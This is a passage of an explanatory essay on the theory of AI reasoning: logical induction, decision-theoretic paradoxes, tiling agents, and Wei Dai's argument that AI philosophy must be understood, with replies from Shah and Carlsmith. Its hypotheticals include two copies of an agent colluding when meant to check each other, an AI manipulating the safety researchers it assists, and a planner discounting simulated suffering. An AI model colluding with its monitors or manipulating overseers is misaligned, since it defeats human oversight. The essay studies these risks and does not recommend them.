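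A real AI has a similar problem because it is smaller than the world and cannot store a complete model of it. Most of the theory assumes "realizability", meaning that the true world is among the reasoner's hypotheses. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the limit on prediction losses still holds without this assumption, but little else does. The reasoner's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match how often things happen, and it may get causes wrong. This is bad in an AI that has to judge plans, because whether a plan works depends on what causes what.

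Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined the most direct repair, in which the agent treats its own actions as more data to predict. They considered one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit back as its reward, and proved that for some sequences of actions the repaired agent never becomes reliably sure of this rule. A person would notice it almost at once. These sequences are ones an adversary would pick, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one by itself. Rescaling the agent's predictions to add up to one solves the problem in every computable deterministic environment.

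An older repair from MIRI gives the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would cause a paradox. An agent with such an oracle can treat other agents of its own kind as ordinary parts of the world. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underrated. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, which they say makes it unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

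Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, takes a different route with infra-Bayesianism, which allows a hypothesis to leave things open. A hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. In the release case, a reviewer who doesn't know how far the five experiments depend on one another could allow any chance of a joint miss from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The worst case in that range gives the 2.4% again, and the reviewer never had to identify the shared assumption. A partial hypothesis like this can be exactly true even though nobody could model the company and its AI in full. (Infra-Bayesian beliefs are slightly richer than sets of distributions, because each element also carries an offset, a constant that enters the expected value.)

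Some of the work on learning in this framework concerns bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the result. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) looks for algorithms whose expected regret, or shortfall from a benchmark, stays below a known limit for every hypothesis in some class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that the learner is compared only with what the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, which is an easier benchmark than the best hypothesis in hindsight. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over conventional agents that learn from rewards, but in a finite setting far simpler than a company.

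Infra-Bayesianism handles incomplete knowledge better than Solomonoff induction does, but someone still has to choose the sets of probability distributions it uses. A set that is too narrow leaves out the danger, while one that is too wide makes every plan look terrible.

### Beliefs about mathematics not yet worked out

A reasoner can have all the evidence it needs and still not have drawn the conclusion. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program one knows completely. If the output depends on a coin toss one didn't see, one has to look at the coin to find out what it is. But if the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, one can work out the output just by thinking.

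Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory in effect assumes that a reasoner who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, an AI that had read the code for its five experiments would already know about any shared assumption the code implied, and the faulty report could not have happened that way.

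Demski and Garrabrant explain what goes wrong if we try to fix this by starting with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and updating them after each proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich mathematical theory. A reasoner with a computable prior therefore starts without a correct hypothesis, and its beliefs can swing wildly as it learns more true mathematics.

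Logical induction uses a market instead of requiring a reasoner's probabilities to be fully consistent. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow process keeps proving theorems, while programs called traders look for prices they can profit from.

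Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements like "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells a share in each statement takes in 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average. By keeping its bets small, the trader can limit its possible losses while its winnings grow for ever. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk. A trader is efficient if its program runs in polynomial time, the usual standard in computer science for calculations that remain feasible as they get larger. A logical inductor must therefore lower its price towards 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

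An old argument for probability theory holds that a rational person's beliefs should never let a bookmaker construct a set of bets on which that person is sure to lose money. A logical inductor has to meet a weaker standard, because it must be safe only from bookmakers who can find such bets efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. It pools the traders it has considered so far and sets each day's prices so that the pool can gain almost nothing.

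Many desirable properties follow from this criterion. A logical inductor learns patterns in mathematics before it can prove them. For example, if a program only produces outputs within a certain range, the inductor comes to expect this without running the program on every input. Its beliefs become fully consistent in the limit. It also learns what its own beliefs are and comes to trust its later beliefs over its present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. No earlier proposal had derived so much from one condition, and logical induction is probably the clearest success of the agent-design programme.

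But these guarantees hold only in the long run. If you replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a finite amount in a million days. The criterion therefore places no limit on how wrong the reasoner can be on any particular day. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport write in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything".

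This matters for any decision that people can't repeat. If the reasoner gives "this release plan is safe" a probability of 99% on the day of the decision, reviewers can't tell from the theory whether its beliefs have become sensible by then. A guarantee about the limit therefore doesn't provide the justified confidence that Zhu wanted. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as impractical and its convergence bounds as poor, and they add that it doesn't make decisions, not even about what to think about next.

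### Choosing an action

The textbook rule for decisions is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. One multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if one takes the action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

Suppose releasing the model is worth 10 if it has no flaw and −1,000 if it does, while delaying is worth 0. If the chance of a flaw is 2.4%, release has an expected utility of about −14, so the company should wait. If the chance is one in 400,000, the expected utility is almost 10, so it should release. The rule takes both the probabilities and the utilities as given, so inaccurate probabilities can lead to a bad decision, and somebody has to supply the goal.

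Even a simple goal is hard to state in a form the rule can use. Soares and Fallenstein consider a system whose only goal is to have as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system's world model uses quantum physics or some later theory, there must be a way to identify which parts of the model count as atoms. They call this ontology identification and list it as an open problem.

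A stranger difficulty arises from the probabilities. To compare actions, an agent has to know what would happen if it took each of them, but it will take only one. An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out which. The probability it gives to any other action A is then zero, and the probability of an outcome B given A becomes

P(B|A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0

which is undefined. The expected utility of the action has no value at all.

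Researchers illustrate the problem with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program and the program of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the design looks sensible.

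The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a proof system that is strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Demski and Garrabrant apply the theorem to the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", which we can call P:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find a proof that favours the $5, and it will take the $5.
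2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can follow this argument.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the agent's reasoning is valid. Its belief that taking the $10 would have brought it nothing is technically true, because it never takes the $10, and thinking for longer won't correct that belief.

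If the search is reordered so that the agent acts on the shortest proof it finds, the agent takes the $10. This works only because the universe is so simple that it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. If the universe did the same thing with a more complicated program, that proof would get longer while the self-fulfilling proof would hardly change in length, and the agent would choose wrongly again.

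One could also make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, so that no action has probability zero. The self-fulfilling proof often still works. When it doesn't, the agent's expectations can be absurd in other ways. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to turn out badly because it only goes right when it is broken, which is a poor reason for going left.

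The agent could also occasionally act at random. This helps it learn about ordinary consequences, but Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where it fails. An applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. If the applicant steals once, at random, the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and may not hold it against them, but being the kind of person who steals would cost them the job. Random trials therefore don't show the agent what would happen if it had a policy of stealing.

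Telling the agent to distrust proofs about its own behaviour does not help either. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that an agent that acts in line with such proofs can be misled by spurious ones, like the proof about the $10. An agent that defies them runs into the "troll bridge" problem, where a similar argument keeps it from crossing a bridge it could cross safely.

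The security guard's problem also arises with exact copies. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither can affect the other's choice, so standard causal reasoning leads each to defect. Yet the copies are certain to choose alike, so they would do better if that choice were to cooperate. Löb's theorem can help if the agent is a program that defects unless it finds a proof, of at most a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against its copy, the statement "both cooperate" is self-fulfilling in the same way as the statement about the bills, so if the length limit is high enough, both find a proof and cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves this with a version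 of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, under a weaker assumption than earlier proofs needed. Such cooperation may be unwelcome in some settings, such as when people meant the two copies to check each other.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, handles a wider range of such cases. It recommends whatever one would have committed to before learning anything about the situation. For example, in one card game, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then gives his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob has an incentive to give his honest belief. If Alice holds a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she then loses a full dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents if she always shows low cards and 25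 cents if she never shows any card, so an updateless Alice hides her card even when it is low.

The theory works best if the agent's earlier self could have foreseen every situation, but a real agent's earlier self couldn't have. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a topic page that Demski edited in May 2026, concedes that an updateless agent "in some senses, does not learn". *pitfalls of building udt agents* argues that this is a safety problem. An ordinary reasoner gradually corrects odd starting beliefs as evidence comes in. An updateless agent keeps using its starting beliefs to weigh its choices, so it may go on sacrificing things in the actual world for the sake of worlds that people ruled out long ago.

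The example shows that "what would happen if I did otherwise" has no accepted definition for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Nobody expects a real AI to pass up $10 because of Löb's theorem, and Demski and Garrabrant explicitly say that this isn't their worry. People manage what-if questions without such a definition, but a standard for judging plans has to compare each plan with its alternatives. In the release case, those alternatives involve the AI's own behaviour and reviewers who try to predict it.

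### Trusting a successor

Recursive self-improvement involves building agents that are smarter than their builder. The builder can't check everything such a successor would do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with two military systems. Existing methods could perhaps verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the builder of an artificial general that has to run a whole war can't know its moves in advance and has to base its trust on how the general reasons.

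Löb's theorem prevents the builder from reasoning that whatever its successor does will be fine because the successor acts only on what it can prove in the builder's own proof system, which is sound. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", and add "P is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P, since P is false, and therefore that the new axiom doesn't contradict T. It has then proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. So the new axiom does contradict T, which means that T already proves P.

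Now let P be "this action is safe". The builder knows that its successor will take the action only if T proves that it is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the builder needs "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". But by Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for actions that T can already prove safe. If the builder instead assumed the corresponding implication for every statement, it could prove everything, including falsehoods. The builder can therefore trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could prove this itself, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

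*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes the problem for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. The simplest solution is for each agent to give its successor a weaker proof system, whose soundness it can prove. But this works against self-improvement because each generation can prove less than the one before, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains.

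Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two constructions that do better. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they produce an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The same paper suggests the simpler precaution of letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. This removes much of the difficulty, but it also removes much of the reason for building a successor.

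An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. It reasons that its successor will either press the button or make sure that a later successor does, so it can safely wait. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one model based on formal logic, naive designs either fall into this procrastination paradox or cannot justify even obviously safe changes to themselves. The partial solutions so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result rather than the best one.

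The obstacle may not apply to real AI systems, which deal in probabilities more than in proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but Soares and Fallenstein were less optimistic because many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early attempts at a probabilistic logic. Agents that don't prove theorems can also run into trouble. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. It offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

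In 2025, Demski and colleagues built on Armstrong's observation by publishing sketches of theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Their first result concerns an updateless agent, which chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks, this agent never prefers to rewrite itself. The result is almost trivial, because the agent has made all its decisions in advance and doesn't need to trust its later self to make them.

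A more interesting theorem covers an agent that decides separately for each observation. It doesn't know what it will do in other situations, only that it will follow the same decision rule there. This agent doesn't prefer to rewrite itself either, but the proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that a rewrite can change the agent's response to only one observation, that the agent's decisions in different situations don't undermine one another, and that the agent can judge how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. The paper compares the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admits that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

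Even a perfect theorem of this type would show only that an agent keeps the properties it has. It would apply equally to an agent that wants its successor released at any cost, because that agent would not want to change either.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* raises a more basic objection to agents that rely on proof. To prove anything about the physical world, an agent has to assume a prior over environments and some probability that its memory is reliable. These assumptions are arbitrary, so proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes for certainty, but it is less damaging to Zhu, who wanted only a way to check that the reasoning is sound given its assumptions.

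The alternative to proof is to watch how a system behaves, but the theory is discouraging here too. Demski and Garrabrant consider programs that should only ever print 1, where printing 0 is a catastrophe, and suppose that nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before printing 0, and the longest such wait grows faster with program length than any function a computer can calculate. To be completely sure of a program by watching it, an observer would have to wait as long as the longest wait for programs of its length. This is a worst case, and testers such as those Shah has in mind don't need complete certainty. But it shows why a long clean record can't by itself rule out a failure that will occur only when the conditions are right.

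### Reasoning from inside the world

These difficulties all arise because a real reasoner is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible version of the game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. The existing theory describes Alexei quite well. Emmy is smaller than her world, so the true world is not among her hypotheses, and most of the guarantees of Bayesian learning don't apply to her. Even if she knew the exact laws of physics, she couldn't work out most of what follows from them. This also disrupts ordinary learning, because she can't judge how well the evidence supports a hypothesis if she doesn't know what it predicts.

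Emmy's decisions suffer too. She can't commit in advance to the best response to every situation, because she will meet some she had never thought of. Bayesian updating is theorists' main account of how an agent stays consistent over time. Without it, her choices on Monday may work against her choices on Tuesday, so she needs some other reason to trust her later self.

Repairing one part therefore tends to require repairing the others. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction to make their theorems about trust more realistic. But updateless agents act on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are arbitrary. The researchers conjecture that some extra conditions would solve this problem, but they have not proved it.

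Demski and Garrabrant, like Soares, don't tie each gap to a particular failure. They think the gaps show that people are using the wrong basic concepts to think about agents, and that developers who build powerful systems with those concepts will be in a bad position. They accept that nobody would ever run AIXI, and study such models to understand something that also matters for systems people can run. This justification makes the research easier to defend but its benefits harder to measure, because no particular accident would count for or against it. It also leaves open whether trained networks resemble these idealised agents at all.

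Bayes' rule and expected utility come closest to practical use, and reviewers could apply them to the release plan with a calculator. None of the four accounts covers philosophical argument.

| Part of reasoning | Formal account | What it guarantees | How far it is from judging the release plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from evidence | Bayes' rule with Solomonoff's weights | Predictions almost as good in the long run as those of any computable predictor | Reviewers can use Bayes' rule now, but nobody can compute the weights, so reviewers must think of the shared blind spot themselves or allow for it in a worst case |
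| Beliefs about mathematics not yet worked out | Logical induction | No efficient trader can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's beliefs at limited risk | Far, because nothing limits the error on the day of the decision |
| Choosing an action | Expected utility, with updateless decision theory for cases that involve prediction | Consistent choices, once somebody supplies the probabilities and the goal | Close for a simple comparison of release and delay, but far where the outcome depends on what others predict the AI will do, and no use for judging its goal |
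| Trusting a successor | Theorems about self-approving agents | Under strong assumptions, the agent doesn't prefer to rewrite itself | Furthest, because no theorem covers a trained model that helps to build the next one |

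## The case that philosophical reasoning must be understood first

Even perfect versions of all four accounts would leave open whose welfare an AI's goal should include and whether its starting probabilities are right. Wei Dai, a computer engineer first known for his work in cryptography, has argued since 2010 that people must either answer such questions before they build very powerful AI or understand how to answer them. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes how he came to this view. The philosophy of science led him to probability theory and then to decision theory, and he then asked where decision theory comes from. It seems to come from philosophers doing philosophy, and nobody understands that activity well enough to program it.

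### Questions that neither experiment nor proof settles

An AI cannot learn what is valuable by experiment or mathematical proof. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), Dai considers an AI powerful enough to rearrange much of the universe. It would have to know which arrangements of matter are worth having, which depends on what consciousness is and which things have it. For example, an experiment can show how an insect reacts to damage, but not how much that reaction matters.

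Threats raise a similar difficulty. Suppose somebody threatens to do damage worth 100 unless an AI hands over something worth 10. Once the threat has been made, giving in is the smaller loss. But an AI that predictably gives in will attract more threats, while one that predictably refuses may attract none, or may meet somebody who carries out the threat anyway. Experiments can measure how often each of these happens, but they can't settle whether a rational agent should judge the single act or the whole policy, and decision theorists disagree about that.

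An AI could also start from the wrong prior. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai points out that an agent that maximises expected utility using Solomonoff's weights could never realise that the weights are wrong, because it judges everything by them. If somebody discovered a device that did something no computer program can do, people might eventually accept that it did, but the agent could not, because none of its hypotheses describes such a device. People, by contrast, invented probability, refined it over centuries, and then found reasons to think that even the refined version is incomplete.

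A mind can therefore be highly intelligent and still unable to do philosophy. Dai wonders why people can do it at all, since it can't have helped their ancestors find food. Perhaps nearly every kind of mind has the ability, perhaps evolution produced it as a side effect, or perhaps humans were lucky. If nearly every kind of mind has it, capable AI will probably have it too, but if humans were lucky, developers could build an AI that surpasses people in science and never notices that its basic assumptions are wrong.

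Philosophers have made mistakes for thousands of years, and most did limited damage because other people could keep arguing. Dai worries that an AI could act on such a mistake at a huge scale, or build it into institutions that nobody can later change.

### How a philosophical error becomes a plan

Suppose a coastal city asks an AI to improve its evacuation plan. The AI can compare plans by simulating the city's 100,000 residents in such detail that each one notices the water, becomes frightened and decides which way to run. It proposes running 10,000 simulated floods, in which an average of 1% of the residents would drown. That would be 10 million simulated drownings, and the AI expects the improved plan to save 500 real people.

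Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the simulated residents have experiences that matter. The AI reasons that only a living body can suffer, that simulated residents have no living bodies, and that the floods therefore harm no one. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is a disputed philosophical claim that the simulation can't test. If the simulation is accurate, its residents will scream for help whether or not they feel anything, because real residents would scream. Reviewers could check the flood model, the code and the arithmetic without finding a mistake.

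The AI could allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Suppose that a simulated drowning is as bad as a real one if simulated minds count. The floods then do more expected harm than good if the probability that simulated minds count exceeds 500 / 10,000,000, or one in 20,000. A probability that low would be hard to justify for a question on which philosophers disagree.

Assuming that simulated minds count is also risky. If they feel nothing, a ban on the simulations would lead to 500 deaths for no benefit, and an AI that aims at the general welfare might divert a real city's electricity to a data centre running simulations of contented people. The calculation also treats uncertainty about morality in the same way as uncertainty about the weather, and philosophers dispute whether that is right.

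### What kind of activity philosophy is

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy in several overlapping ways, and each description suggests a different difficulty in training an AI to do it.

He starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions for which they have no established method. Developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding answers that a program confirms are correct, but no such program exists for questions without an established method. When somebody finds a reliable way to check answers to a question, it usually becomes part of science or mathematics, so the questions left in philosophy are the hardest to train on.

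Dai also sees philosophy as how people deal with unfamiliar situations. A trained system can fail on cases unlike those it learned from, a problem called distributional shift. People sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused instead of confidently applying an old rule, as when they ask whether moral concern should extend to insects. Dai wrote that machine learning algorithms extrapolate to such cases essentially at random. That is too strong for today's language models, which often respond sensibly to new questions. But this doesn't show that a model will detect the case where its old rule stops working.

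One reader suggested that a Bayesian agent with a broad prior already has something like confusion. After a coin comes up heads 1,000 times in a row, the agent is almost sure the next toss will be heads. A single tail makes it less sure, and it should then explore before it bets again. This reasonably explains surprise about facts. But the AI in the flood case might predict everything its simulated residents do, and so never be surprised, yet it could still be wrong about whether they suffer.

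Dai suggests that philosophy may even be able to solve any kind of problem, though very slowly. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that there is obviously some progress, but less than people would like. Dai thinks the slowness explains why philosophy has been most useful when people applied it to methods, such as working out how science should proceed or developing logic, rather than to individual scientific questions or theorems. He would like to apply it to philosophy itself in the same way. The slowness also makes it harder to train AI systems to do philosophy, because developers have few finished examples and human graders can't keep up with a fast system.

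Dai also describes philosophy as a debate without a fixed end. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing mistakes. In philosophy, there may be no number of rounds that is always enough to settle a dispute. Dai compares this to an imaginary computer, described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops changing its answer and the final answer is right, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is final.

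If moral opinion works like this, training a model to reproduce current opinion is risky even if the training succeeds. A model that perfectly reproduced the views of European slave traders in 1700 would have defended slavery. Today's opinions are only the latest output of the process by which people came to reject slavery, so developers would need to reproduce that process.

### Understanding philosophy or imitating it

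In 2013, Dai saw three ways for AI developers to deal with unsolved philosophical problems. By the time he wrote *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, other people's suggestions had brought the number to five.

| Route | What it involves | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the questions first | People solve the important problems and program in the answers | Nobody can foresee every question an AI will meet |
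| Solve metaphilosophy | People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program it in | Few people have tried, and there is little visible progress |
| Learn from people | The AI imitates human philosophers or consults simulations of them | It is hard to test a copy of something one doesn't understand |
| Pause for reflection | Humanity stops technological progress before it colonises space and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy | Everyone would have to cooperate |
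| Keep AI open to correction | AIs protect the users who care about philosophy until those users find the answers | AIs may corrupt the users' values before then |

He thought the second route was perhaps the most promising, though he wasn't optimistic about it. So few people have worked on metaphilosophy that their lack of success doesn't show the problem is beyond human ability.

The third route is closest to how developers build AI now. To show what it might miss, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into thinking of new arguments, evaluating arguments, and changing over time in how one does both. In the debate about simulated minds, someone might think of the argument that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, so a simulated brain might feel nothing. She then has to judge how good the argument is. After a year of thinking about it, she may find such comparisons less persuasive than she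 used to.

Evaluation looks easiest to train, because philosophers can grade arguments and a model can learn to predict the grades. Developers could then search for the arguments that score highest. But an intensive search may find arguments that exploit the model's errors instead of good ones, and Dai doubts that developers can safely leave out the other two activities, coming up with ideas and gradually changing one's judgement. Original ideas are rare, so there is little data on how people come up with them. Changes in a philosopher's judgement are mostly invisible, because she publishes her arguments but not the state of mind that produced them. Dai accepts that training only evaluation might work, but says nobody has grounds for confidence in it.

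A reader proposed building a series of better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning that wasn't in their training data. People would act only on answers that most of the models found acceptable. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a whole class of problems that nobody yet knew about. The five experiments in the release case had the same weakness, since they shared an assumption and their agreement was therefore weak evidence.

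Dai instead wants an understanding of philosophy at least as good as people's present understanding of mathematics or science. There have been few attempts to develop one. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay from a group that studies the future of AI, identifies philosophical reasoning with the mental algorithms that break a subject down into valid higher-level concepts. For example, physicists can mostly ignore psychology because earlier philosophical work drew a useful boundary between the two subjects. The essay proposes to start by formalising the algorithms that find such boundaries.

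This could explain how philosophy gives rise to new sciences, and researchers could test it by checking whether an algorithm rediscovers useful concepts. It seems less helpful in ethics, because someone could clearly distinguish a simulated resident's information processing, behaviour and experience and still not know which of these makes a drowning bad.

### Leaving the questions to people

Rohin Shah, who defended testing against Zhu, was most optimistic about the fifth route. A corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it and helps them do so, would not need to be a good philosopher at the start. Shah expected that enough of its overseers would care about getting philosophy right, though he said he was very uncertain. He also thought they would worry about the AI changing their values, and that a corrigible AI would take care not to change them.

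Dai answered that an AI in a fast-moving world would have to ask its overseers about many things, and that being asked can itself change what people value. Shah suggested holding back the risky questions until the overseers and the AI had worked out a theory of how values become corrupted. But Dai considers such a theory philosophy too. If people have made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time AI reaches human level, he doubts that the AI will help them much with it. He also expects companies to invest more in technical skill, which customers pay for, than in philosophical skill. Shah thought that philosophy may instead be the area where AI has the most room to improve on people, because people are only just capable of it, though he didn't put much weight on this guess.

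Another reader asked whether a fairly good future requires people to solve hard philosophical problems. Dai admitted there is a significant chance it doesn't, but he wouldn't want to rely on that. So his argument, like Zhu's, is mainly about what would justify confidence. He does not claim that disaster is certain without a theory of philosophy.

### If philosophy has no correct method

In the discussion of Dai's 2023 post, one commenter suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people may simply make things up from their assumptions and surroundings. The commenter also distrusted long chains of abstract reasoning without feedback from the world, and expected to learn more by building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions could be answered by building a company. He took the first objection more seriously, writing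 that he had considered the possibility himself and wished more people would study it.

Another commenter argued that this would make metaphilosophy more urgent. A sufficiently intelligent AI might discover a correct method if one exists, but if none does, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand decisions to something smarter than themselves.

This is a good answer, but it would make metaphilosophy a description of a human practice, much as a grammar describes a language, and no longer a standard of correct reasoning that any intelligent being should accept. People also don't all share one practice, as Dai himself pointed out in January 2026 in the discussion of *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He wrote that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. Developers seem to face a choice between imposing their own tradition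 on everyone and having AI reproduce the whole range of traditions, and he finds neither acceptable.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*. The post argues that people know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe isn't five minutes old with false traces of a longer past, and that stars go on existing after they recede beyond the visible universe. It also argues that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and philosophical ability came along with general intelligence, so perhaps the same will happen in AI. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

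The examples show that a belief can be reasonable without a test to confirm it. But almost everyone already agrees about the age of the universe. On questions like those about simulated minds, where an AI's answer would matter most, people have no such agreement to check it against.

### A special problem or an ordinary one

Some critics accept that AI could produce bad philosophy but deny that this needs separate attention. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to write philosophy that looks good but isn't, and the same training could produce economic policies that look good but do harm. If developers learned to reward honest and competent work in general, they would get both better philosophy and better economics.

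The two failures have the same cause, but people are less likely to notice the philosophical one. A government that follows bad economic advice will eventually see prices or unemployment move the wrong way. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, draws a similar contrast in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Evaluators can practise on old forecasts with known outcomes and try out safety arguments on systems where a mistake would do little harm. In ethics, they can see that opinion has changed but not whether it has improved.

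Carlsmith nevertheless thinks philosophy belongs with other work that is hard to check. He defines "human-like philosophy" as the kind that people would endorse after reflection, and distinguishes being able to do it from being disposed to do it. A superintelligent AI is by assumption better than people at everything, so it would know how people would extend their ideas of honesty or harm to a new case. The danger is that it would reason differently when it had to decide. On this view, the flood planner might know what people would conclude about simulated minds and still use a different standard.

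He also thinks that people often exaggerate how much philosophy AI safety requires. Developers need systems that follow instructions and don't try to escape human control, not systems they could trust to run the universe forever. It takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that killing people or lying about one's motives is wrong. An AI's idea of honesty can differ somewhat from ours, as long as it leads to honest behaviour in the cases that matter. Developers could build such AIs first and then use them to help with the subtler questions.

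Manipulation is his main exception. Any advanced AI that helps with safety research will be in a position to manipulate the researchers, so it needs a sound idea of manipulation from the start. It can't always rely on asking people. A very capable AI may be able to predict how a person will respond to each phrasing of a question. It can't ask the person which phrasing is fair, because it would have to phrase that question too, and it might know which answer each phrasing would produce. Other cases may be too complicated for people to understand, or may leave no time to ask.

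To make AI better at philosophy, Carlsmith would train models on good examples of people applying a principle to a new situation, have leading philosophers grade the results, and study how the models' reasoning carries over to unfamiliar cases. He would also inspect the reasoning directly and use AI to help the graders. This requires much less than a complete theory of philosophy, but it assumes that graders can tell a good argument from one that merely persuades them, at least often enough to correct the model.

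Dai doubts this. In his reply he wrote that human feedback is slow and expensive, and that human judgement may not be safe when a superhuman system is optimising against it. He also objected to relying on AIs to develop philosophical ability eventually. They might surpass people in most fields while their philosophy lagged behind or became distorted, and by then it could be too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way to avoid this, in which the AIs realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand the implications, but he expects them to lack this insight by default.

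Carlsmith agrees that the timing may matter, which brings the two positions closer together. The main problem is disposition, as he argues, if AI systems gain philosophical ability along with their other abilities. But if they gain it years later, capable systems will already be making decisions that require it.

### Whether judgement lags behind checkable skill

AI has advanced very quickly where a machine or an expert can check the answer. In mathematics, for instance, AI has solved a fairly well-known problem posed by Paul Erdős that people had already worked on extensively.

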